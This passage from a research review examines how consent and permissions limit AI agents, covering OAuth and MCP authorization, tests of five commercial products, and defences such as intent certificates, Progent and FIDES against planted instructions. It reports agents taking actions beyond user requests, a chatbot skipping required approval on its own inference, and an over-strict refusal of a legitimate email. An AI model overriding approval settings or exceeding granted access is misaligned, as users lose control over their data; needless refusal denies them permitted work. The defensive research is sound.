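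Wu and colleagues stress that preferences were often consistent within a domain. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data, describes preferences as highly varied between people and across contexts. The data support both descriptions, since about 85% of participants gave uniform answers within entertainment or smart-home requests, but only 32% to 44% did so within shopping, finance or travel. Preferences are therefore easiest to predict for data such as hobbies, where a mistake matters least.

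### Rules in advance or approval each time

Another possibility is to let users write their own rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

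One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Review by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
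| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest excess actions, mainly because its members left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions that the agent asked about. In this group, 148 excess actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being protected.

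The model had asked participants about all seven excess actions, and they still approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in plain language but did not say that it went beyond the original request. Including that information might have mattered more than adding another prompt. But approval isn't always a mistake. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because it seemed useful, and so extended the task themselves.

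The group with the most prompts blocked the most, which doesn't fit a simple account of permission fatigue. But the whole study took about 11 minutes, and fatigue might take weeks to develop. Yan can't say why people with their own rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category stopped seeing its prompts, so the remaining answers may have come from more permissive people. The difference from model review was also no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

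In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants that gave the user different roles, and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every context. In one example, someone emails to ask the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The mailbox owner may be the only person who knows whether the sender is a relative, so automatic review cannot replace asking the owner.

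Simulation makes it easy to test what would happen if users became tired and approved everything. Because the researchers have to decide how a tired user behaves, *Janus* can show that fatigue would damage a design, but not how quickly real people reach that point. Yan adds that one of the assistants in *Janus* turns a single decision into a broader rule, which may not suit later cases. This is function creep on a small scale, and it starts with the user's own approval.

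### Defaults

Defaults need no attention at the moment of use, and the banner experiments show that they strongly affect the outcome. Unticked boxes protected nearly everyone who didn't bother to choose. In Yan's simulated day, a default of "never" for private information would have blocked every excess action in that category without stopping anything the user had requested. Yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

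A strict default would work less well for spending, because the same category covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they hadn't mentioned. Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient. A short countdown could replace the prompt for actions the user can reverse. These ideas seem sensible, but the study didn't test them.

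Keeping a default setting also reveals little about what a person wants. If almost everyone keeps the setting they find, whoever chose it has largely decided the outcome. That is acceptable when an unnecessary use is off by default, since anyone who wants it can turn it on. When the use is on by default, people who never noticed the setting appear to have consented.

### After the answer

The banner studies measured clicks and the agent studies mostly measured permissions, so neither can show whether the recipient later kept to the purpose. Utz and colleagues made sure their own notices respected each visitor's choice, but some websites do not. Nouwens and colleagues cite work by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. About 7.7% of the banners ignored the visitor's answer. In the German survey, 12 of the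 94 people asked about "decline" expected the site to behave as if they had accepted, as some sites do.

People who work with agents seem to be aware of this problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of software practitioners, users cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could later work out what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended partly on time and fatigue. The researchers recommend keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for, and holding to those limits when the agent changes its plan. Software has to do both after the user has answered the prompt.

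## Inspections of deployed agents: what scopes and permission settings restrict

After a user answers a prompt, software has to turn the answer into limits on the agent. For an agent connected to outside services, these limits are mostly OAuth scopes and a few settings in the agent's menus. Researchers have examined them by reading specifications and source code and by trying the products.

### Connecting an assistant to a mailbox

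Suppose the mailbox owner connects the assistant in April to find a supplier's March invoice. The connection could work like this:

1. The assistant sends the mail server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the scopes the assistant needs.
2. The assistant opens a page from the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the mail server. This page is the consent screen, which names the application and the access it wants, such as "read your email".
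3. The owner approves, and the assistant receives an access token. It often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens later.
4. The assistant attaches the access token to each request, starting with a search for the supplier's name.

Access tokens often expire within about an hour, which limits the damage if someone steals one. But a refresh token can keep the connection working for months without another consent screen. If the owner asks the assistant in June to plan a holiday, it can search the mailbox for old hotel bookings with the permission it got for the invoice. The mail server checks only that the token is valid and covers reading, so it allows the search. The owner may well be happy with this new use of the mailbox, but hasn't been asked to approve it.

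The task could go on record at several points:

| Stage | What the systems normally record | Where the task could go |
|---|---|---|
| Consent screen | The application and its scopes | The user's request, "find the March invoice" |
| Access token | Scopes, the intended server and an expiry time | A task number, or conditions such as the sender |
| Refresh | That the old permission still stands | A check on whether the task has ended |
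| Each call | The operation and the message | The task number |
| Log | Which application opened which message, and when | The task number, for an auditor to compare |

A recorded task would still be a declared purpose, like the ones analysts type into a purpose-based database. But recording it honestly is easier with an agent, because the user has already written the task down. If the application copied the user's words into the request before the model read any mail, instructions planted in a message couldn't change the record. The mail server still couldn't check whether opening a particular message helps to find an invoice, but an auditor could compare the log with the recorded task.

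### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common format for connecting AI applications to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools such as "search mail" and carries out the agent's calls to them. The client is the part of the AI application that connects to the server.

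Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets the access rules for the protocol's current version, the fifth, dated 28 July 2026. The rules bind each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another one. A malicious calendar server therefore can't use the token it receives to open the owner's mailbox. A server also may not pass a client's token on to another service, so an MCP server that is separate from the mail provider needs a second credential for the provider. The limits on the first token don't apply to the second credential.

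Binding a token to a server also requires support from the authorization server, according to the security rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), although clients must send the MCP server's name either way. Even perfect binding limits only which server accepts the token, not which task it is used for. A search for an invoice and a search for hotel bookings go to the same server with the same token, so both are allowed.

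The rules on scopes let permissions build up. Suppose the assistant starts with a scope for reading, and the owner later asks it to send a reply. The server rejects the call and names the scope for sending. The client should then request that scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that the new token keeps them. After one more consent screen for the owner, the assistant can send mail during every task, including the next search for an invoice. The authorization text has a procedure for adding scopes but none for dropping them when a task ends.

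The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't say which scopes it needs, the client should request everything on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should contain only the minimum for basic functions, but the server's developer writes it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how permissions grow as developers add scopes for new features and never remove the scopes for retired ones. It also cites email summarisers that can send or delete messages.

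Implementers can decide much of the rest. Authorization is optional in MCP, and requesting only the necessary scopes is a recommendation. The authorization server need not issue refresh tokens. An MCP server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages directly with the application shouldn't use this procedure. It takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key saved in a settings file. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, point out that many local servers inherit all of the agent's privileges on the computer. A local mail tool could then read the owner's tax folder even if its token covers only mail.

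Many servers on the internet don't follow these token rules either. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 working servers. About 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, while many others offered their tools without any authentication. A fixed key usually works until somebody replaces it, and it involves no consent screen that could state a purpose. Dhamsania warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) that servers that do use OAuth may follow outdated rules.

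MCP's maintainers have acknowledged some of these limits. Soria Parra and Delimarsky wrote in *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026) that authorization "is built around a person approving access in a browser". They want servers to have a standard way to recognise agents that work while the user is away or that pass narrower authority to other agents. They also plan to finish support for tokens that work only for a holder who can prove they have the matching key. That would make a stolen token useless, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from using a token for the wrong task, because the assistant would hold the right key for every task.

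*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension, stable since June, that lets an organisation approve MCP servers centrally instead of each user deciding. Employees get access when they first log in. The extension responds to complaints about repeated consent prompts, and an administrator may well choose more carefully than a busy employee. But the administrator approves the connection before anyone has a task, so the permission has to be wide enough for whatever employees might ask.

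### What OAuth extensions add

Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, let an application describe the access it wants in structured fields instead of a short label. A request for the invoice might contain:

```
{
  "type": "mail_search",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "sender": "billing@supplier.example",
  "received_after": "2026-03-01",
  "purpose": "find the March invoice"
}
```

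The consent screen can show these details, and the token can carry them. The extension provides the structure, but each service must define its own fields and write the code that checks them. As with caveats on a macaroon, a mail server could enforce the sender and the date but not the purpose. The purpose line could still help the owner decide whether to consent and help an auditor later.

Transaction tokens, which the IETF has been developing, apply after a request has entered a company's systems. The first service to receive the request sends the token that came with it to a separate token service, which issues a short-lived token describing the transaction and signs it so that later services can't change the details. If the transaction is "read message 4,012", an internal service that receives the token could refuse to export the whole mailbox. The tokens only help inside systems that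 check them, so a mail provider's use of them doesn't restrict what the assistant's company does with the message after receiving it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, compare what agents need with what OAuth and its common extensions provide, and find fundamental mismatches. An earlier version of their draft, *Authorization use cases*, traces much of the problem to OAuth's assumption that a user is present and approves a fixed set of scopes at the start.

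*Agent Operation Authorization* (2025) comes closest to recording a purpose. It proposes a token field that lists the operations an agent may perform and the conditions on them. The field can also include the user's prompt in a form that shows whether anyone has altered it. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) combines several proposals, including detailed rules for operations and cryptographic evidence of what the user agreed to. All of these are individual drafts that mail providers have no duty to adopt.

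### Permission settings in five products

Commercial agents add controls of their own. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fourteen let people write policies, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 16 let people configure the agent's scope. Such controls are common, but one has to try them to learn what they restrict.

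Michael and Roesner tested five products in late May and early June 2026. They set up each one in a clean environment with a new account, then connected the chatbots to a Gmail account created for the test and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They assigned tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and tried the tasks again.

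| Product | Main control | Weakness they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action | It sometimes skipped approval under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to files | Older sessions kept their access |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for every action that a permission covers | Users could not approve anything in advance |
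| ChatGPT, agent mode | None for its remote browser | It used Gmail without the permission required elsewhere |
| Codex | Prompts, or an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer applied to every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed that the application had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log entry supports the main finding.

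The inference has some basis, since the user had asked for a draft, and a draft does little harm until someone sends it. Task-bound authorization also infers permission from the task. But the setting's name implies that users will be prompted, and they could turn off the hidden review only by blocking the tool altogether. The review also leaves the decision to a language model, which a planted instruction might mislead. Codex used a similar reviewer, but it was off by default and users who turned it on could turn it off again.

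Automatic checks can also be too strict. ChatGPT refused to send a harmless email because the email's text imitated a well-known form of planted instruction. The user had clearly asked ChatGPT to send it, but no setting allowed it.

The problem in Claude Cowork was that old sessions kept their permissions. A new session started without access to the folders that the user had opened earlier, but a reopened session could still read or delete files in them, despite a notice suggesting otherwise. The researchers found no way to withdraw this access permanently except through the operating system, if it offered one, or by uninstalling the app. Someone who granted access in May to sort holiday photos might reopen that session in November for a different job, having forgotten that the permission was still there.

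Michael and Roesner told Anthropic about the "Needs approval" behaviour on 2 July 2026. Their paper reports neither a reply nor a fix, and the products may have changed since the tests.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that approvals can also carry over to later tasks and sessions in three programming agents. Codex stores the opening words of an approved command, Gemini CLI stores the command's name, and Goose stores the tool's name. None of these records identifies the task for which the user gave approval.

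*Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a separate review of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, found similar problems. Michael and Roesner list three of its findings: permissions were too coarse, options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and the permission that took effect was broader than the one users had selected. For example, a user might approve a single search while the token behind it covers the whole mailbox. Since two teams found similar problems in different sets of products, the problems are probably not limited to one company's design.

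Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading a page on another, so a recipe site can't read the webmail in the next tab. An agent built into the browser that works in both tabs could carry information between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with such agents and found that the rules on how the agent could interact with pages varied widely.

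### What researchers have proposed instead

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals, which were mostly stricter than the products. They started with 30 and excluded nine for reasons such as setting the same rules for every user. Twelve of the 21 proposals reduced the effort of setting permissions, 11 used formally defined rules, and 12 enforced their rules without letting a language model decide, but none fully combined all three.

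The products did better than the proposals at letting users change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems learned from each decision but gave users no way to undo that learning. This is a serious omission for purpose binding, because a permission that suited one task may not suit the next. If users can't withdraw approvals, an agent could gradually accumulate enough of them to do almost anything.

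### How much permission is excess

Measuring excess permission requires comparing what a program is allowed to do with what it needs to do. *MAP* (2026) makes this comparison for MCP servers that use relational databases. The researchers identified 272 such projects from 10,862 server records. For 254 of them, they compared the database privileges requested in the setup instructions with the operations visible in the code.

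In 207 projects (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher class of privilege than the code appeared to need. A server that only reads sales figures for reports might require an account that can also change them. In 47 projects, the instructions explicitly called for an administrator account or all privileges. These privileges belong to the second credential in the mailbox example, which the MCP server uses to access the service behind it. Narrowing the token between the agent and the MCP server doesn't narrow that credential.

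The figure describes the permissions developers ask for. Some operators will have ignored the instructions and created a narrower account. Others may have given one account to several services with different roles, in which case the account has to cover everything any of them needs, and the database can't identify which role a command belongs to. The code may also understate what a server needs, because an agent can influence the database commands the server produces while running. Even allowing generously for such errors, 81.5% suggests that excess permission is normal among these servers, though it is weak evidence about servers for mail or calendars.

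*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed 2,562 MCP applications and flagged 613 for risks to files. An application that organises documents needs access to files, so this count measures how many applications could do damage, not how many have access they don't need.

Software can estimate fairly well which permissions a server needs. Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated lists of required permissions from their source code. They sent 96 of these lists to the developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% of them correct without changes. The lists are good enough for a first draft of a policy, but a system that enforced them unchecked would block some legitimate work or leave some unnecessary access in place. It would also set one policy for the whole server, though an agent may not need all of that access for a given task. Researchers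 have tested other systems that narrow authority task by task.

The same measurement is harder for skills, packages of instructions that teach an agent how to do a job. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model chooses the tools while it works. The same skill can therefore lead to different calls depending on the model and the surrounding text, so reading the skill isn't enough to determine which permissions it needs. Marketplaces already offer more than a million skills.

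A permission setting restricts an agent only if the agent can't bypass it. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. In all four agents, the software that restricts file access runs with the same privileges as the software that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text processing may be able to bypass the file limits. The researchers think established operating-system techniques could repair many of these faults. Until then, safe use requires careful configuration and detailed knowledge of the system, which most people who want help with email lack.

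### What outsiders cannot establish

Michael and Roesner could not read the code of the five commercial products, so they inferred the rules from the agents' behaviour and, for the Claude chatbot, from its logged calls. An agent that asks for approval ten times might still not ask the eleventh time, because a language model may make the decision and its answers vary. Repeated tests can catch a product breaking its own setting, as they did with the email draft, but can't prove that it always follows the setting.

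Outsiders know even less about what happens to data after the agent has read it. When the researchers withdrew a permission, they could check whether the agent's next attempt failed, but this didn't show whether the company had kept copies of messages the agent had already opened or used them for training. Most proposed permission systems don't try to solve this problem because their designers assume the agent's provider is trustworthy. Only one of the 21 systems, GAAP, tries to protect users' data from the provider.

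## Controlled tests: limiting an agent's authority to the current task

Commercial agents mostly attach a permission to a service or a session. Researchers have built alternatives that narrow an agent's standing permissions for each request. They test these systems in environments with known tasks and planted attacks, so they can count both the harmful actions that get through and the useful work that doesn't get done.

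### Narrowing without widening

The alternatives share one idea, that a request may narrow the standing permission but never widen it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, write this as

P_session(u) ≼ P_static(a)

Here u is the user's request, a is the connected application, and ≼ means "no more permissive than". The static policy covers everything the agent may ever do for the organisation, and the session policy covers what it may do for this request. If the static policy forbids deletion, no request can allow it, even if the software that interprets requests makes a mistake.

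A session policy that copies the static one satisfies the rule, so the rule alone doesn't keep the agent to what the user asked. For example, if an agent's token allows it to read and export records and the user asks for a summary, a session policy that permits both operations satisfies the rule but still lets the agent export the records. Zhu and Wang treat keeping the agent within the request as a separate guarantee with three conditions. The system must interpret the request correctly, it must not underestimate what each call could do, and no call may bypass the check.

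### Intent certificates

Zhu and Wang put a gateway between the agent and the application. Suppose the user writes "summarize this period's records" and the agent's token also allows export. The gateway handles the request like this:

1. It takes only the user's own message. Attachments, web pages and earlier tool results could contain planted instructions, so they can't authorise anything.
2. A classifier, which can be a language model or a set of rules, turns the message into an intent certificate. This is a short-lived record of the permitted actions (read and summarise), the records they cover (this period's) and the limits on effects (no export and no changes). The sample certificate in the paper lasts five minutes.
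3. The gateway removes the export tool from the list that the agent's model can see.
4. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool and its arguments with the certificate. It refuses a call to the hidden export tool, and also a read that reaches back over several years.
5. The gateway runs a call that fits the certificate and carries little risk. It turns riskier calls into drafts or asks for confirmation, and it asks the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

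The fourth step is necessary because a tool the task requires can still allow actions the task doesn't require. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, hiding the other tools doesn't stop the agent from entering 2,350. In one test with three models under attack, hiding unneeded tools reduced the share of unsafe proposals only from 50–93% to 44–70%, depending on the model.

Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one of them, the first certificate covers only searching, and the gateway issues the second after the user picks a record. The invoice task could work similarly, with one certificate for finding the message and another for opening it. The search would still need fairly wide access, but only briefly.

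### What the certificates stopped

The main test had 34 synthetic tasks, of which 12 were legitimate and 22 were attacks or ambiguous requests. Zhu and Wang ran each task three times with each of three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B), for 306 trials. The models planned the calls and also wrote the certificates.

| Type of trial | Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|---|
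| Attack or ambiguous (198) | Unsafe action completed | 0 |
| | Unsafe action accepted as a draft | 40 |
| Legitimate (108) | Task completed outright | 0 |
| | Draft waiting for review | 36 |
| | Malformed or unknown call | 68 |
| | Request for clarification | 4 |

The share of attack or ambiguous trials that ended in an unsafe draft ranged from 9% with Llama to 27% with Qwen. A draft does not change the records until somebody approves it, but reviewers may well do so, as participants in Yan's simulated day often approved excess actions.

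The zero in the first row is weak evidence, because the system didn't complete any of the legitimate tasks either. Zhu and Wang built the certificates on top of OpenPort, an existing gateway that already turns changes into drafts. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, OpenPort had no unsafe executions even without certificates. The trials with real models included no runs on OpenPort alone, so they don't show how much the certificates contributed.

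The scripted test shows that the enforcement works when the certificate is correct. With OpenPort alone, every attack or ambiguous task left an unjustified high-risk tool visible or led to an unsafe draft, but none did with certificates the researchers had written themselves.

Models were much worse at writing certificates. They identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 came from attempts to inflate an amount when the certificate had loose limits or none. In the other 16, an attack disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. Zhu and Wang re-scored the trials under stricter rules for limits, which removed all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the useful ones from 36 to 15. They wrote those rules after looking at the failures, so the rules may fit these tasks better than new tasks.

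Both researchers list the company Accentrust as an affiliation alongside their universities, and both helped write the OpenPort protocol. They designed the tasks and set the correct answers without independent annotators. They acknowledge these limits and the prototype's low usefulness. Stronger models would probably write better certificates and make fewer malformed calls, but that needs testing, ideally by someone else and on real requests.

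### Progent: rules for each call

Intent certificates ignore instructions in an email, which is a problem when the user wants the agent to follow them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) discusses a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular message. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list.

Progent limits which tools the agent can call and with what arguments, using rules such as "allow a Slack message only to this recipient". For each call, the software first checks the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. It doesn't use a language model to make that decision.

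A language model writes the rules, starting from the user's request. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for the message with the to-do list. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. If one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model could be misled into proposing permission to send email.

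Progent compares each proposal with the current rules using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other proposal is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker misleads the model that writes the rules.

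Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. Both the agent and the rule writer used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| Rules from the request only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
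| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with similar task completion. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. An alternative defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse on AgentDojo because it ignored tool-call arguments, so it either blocked a tool the task required or left that tool open to misuse.

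The 1.0% figure comes from the setting that approves every expansion, which the researchers chose as a worst case. In that setting the solver's check didn't stop anything, so the protection came from the model writing sensible rules and the software enforcing them. The formal guarantee matters only if somebody refuses bad expansions. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so asking people to approve them needn't interrupt them often. Automatically refusing all expansions let even fewer attacks through.

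The gain from Progent is also smaller with models that resist attacks better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

These results are better evidence about harmful actions than about unnecessary reading, because the researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every AgentDojo task, whether or not the request called for them. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within its rules, such as one that steers an agent shopping for headphones towards the attacker's brand.

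### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) relies less on a model's judgment about permissions. It starts from the services' public documentation, which lists the operations that each OAuth scope permits. It ranks one scope as broader than another if it permits everything the other does and more.

The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. A solver then chooses the scopes with the lowest total cost:

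minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v

Here x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan. Suppose a plan needs two calendar operations. One narrow scope covers the first and permits four operations, another covers the second and permits three, and a broad scope covers both but permits twelve. The solver picks the two narrow scopes because their counts add up to 7, which is less than the broad scope's 12.

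MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't have yet. It then checks each call and adds the user's real credential only if the call passes, so the agent never holds that credential.

The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Commercial models matched the solver's choice in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. The comparison favours the solver somewhat, because the solver's own cost measure defines the right answer. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The tests didn't count completed tasks. They also included no attacks, so the case for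 MiniScope's safety rests on its design.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check real products. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when 32 would have covered the tools it offered. The extra permissions let it change and delete mail, although it was advertised only for reading mail. They found six such excesses among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

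But the smallest available permission can still be far broader than the task needs. Gmail has no scope for a single message, so the narrowest permission MiniScope can choose for the invoice is read-only access to the whole mailbox. MiniScope isn't designed to stop an agent from misusing a scope it already has. If the user chooses "Always allow", the scope carries over to every later task, and the solver treats it as already granted.

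"Smallest" can also be ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. One scope might give access to the subject line of every message, and another to the full text of messages in one folder. Neither contains the other, and counting operations doesn't show which exposes more.

An agent's plan may be more intrusive than its task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang, compares two ways of preparing a report. The agent could process the approved records locally, or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, so a solver given only that plan will grant them all. Zhou and Zhang suggest that agents first look for an adequate plan within their current permissions.

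### CaMeL and FIDES: labels on data

A rule about tool calls can allow the agent to email a colleague even when the text comes from a confidential file. CaMeL and FIDES address this with information-flow control. They label data and check the labels before each call.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose the user asks it to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

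1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice and extracts those two values. It has no way to give the planning model instructions.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before the payment, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

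A planted instruction in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the invoice. It could still change the account number. The tag shows that the number came from an email, so a policy could refuse to pay an account that isn't in the user's address book.

This protection has practical drawbacks. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how many tasks the agent completes, whereas developers can add Progent between an existing agent and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the Python-like language used for CaMeL's programs with one designed for security, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

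*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one file, and Ben, Cem and Dora may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that combines them. A text with any untrusted part counts as untrusted.

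FIDES can then enforce two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. Under the first policy, a simple agent couldn't send anything after reading a stranger's email, because all its later decisions would count as untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model receives the variable's name but not its contents. It can call a tool to send the contents to a colleague, or have a separate model summarise them into another variable. If a decision depends on the text, the planning model can query the separate model for a yes or no, which limits an attacker's influence to a single bit.

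On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every planted-instruction attack when Costa and colleagues used suitable policies, but some attacks worked without policy checks. With the policies on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The researchers also ran FIDES with the policies off to measure the effect of hiding data in variables on its own, and it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner.

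FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but it doesn't stop indirect leaks, such as an advertisement shown only to people with a certain diagnosis. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule too limiting because it would block almost any call with visible effects once the agent had read something confidential.

Even a one-bit answer can have a large effect. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a system that asks a source whether a draft has approval for release outside the organisation. A "yes" could release the whole document. The system therefore has to limit the form of the answer and also check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

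The main gap for purpose binding is that these labels describe sources and readers, not the task. Suppose the planning model misreads "this period" and retrieves three years of records for the user. The request is trusted and the user is allowed to read all the records, so neither policy blocks the read. An intent certificate with the right dates would have blocked it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the assumption behind this line of work that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy.

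### What has to be right

Each design moves the difficult judgment to a different place.

| Design | What has to be right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Intent certificates | The reading of the request and the description of each tool's effects | The certificate omits the amount, and an inflated entry becomes a draft |
| Progent | The rules that a model writes and the decisions on expansions | A tired user approves permission to send email |
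| MiniScope | The documentation of scopes and the user's approval | A scope permits an operation that its documentation omits |
| CaMeL and FIDES | The labels, the policies and the planning model | A confidential file has a label that lets anyone read it |

Finer limits seem to depend more on a correct reading of the request. MiniScope's solver doesn't have to interpret "this period", but it also can't enforce that limit. Intent certificates can enforce the dates, but only if a model extracts them correctly. *Beyond OAuth* also derives limits from the wording of a task, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into pieces for this purpose can be ambiguous.

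Tool descriptions are a weak point for any system that relies on them. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The rules still match, so the permission now covers a disclosure nobody approved.

A limit can also get lost between two systems that both work correctly. A user might approve sending one summary to Alice, and the software might record that accurately but issue a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service would then accept the credential for a message to Bob. To prevent this, the credential must carry the limits on recipient and content, or another check must apply them before the request reaches the mail service.

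The test results can't be used to rank the designs because the researchers used different tasks, models and measures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, user effort and delay along with blocked attacks. Of the designs here, Progent has the best combination of published results, with few successful attacks and little loss of useful work, though mostly for actions rather than reading. The designs can work together. A certificate could keep the agent from exporting records, and FIDES could keep the summary from reaching someone who isn't allowed to read the records.

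### When authority outlives the task

All these systems check each call as the agent makes it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes this from least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime, because unneeded access can remain afterwards even if every call was acceptable at the time.

Suppose the user extends the request, asking the assistant to summarise this period's records, have a second agent review the summary, and email it to a client on Friday. Zhou and Zhang's survey identifies several ways authority could outlast such a task.

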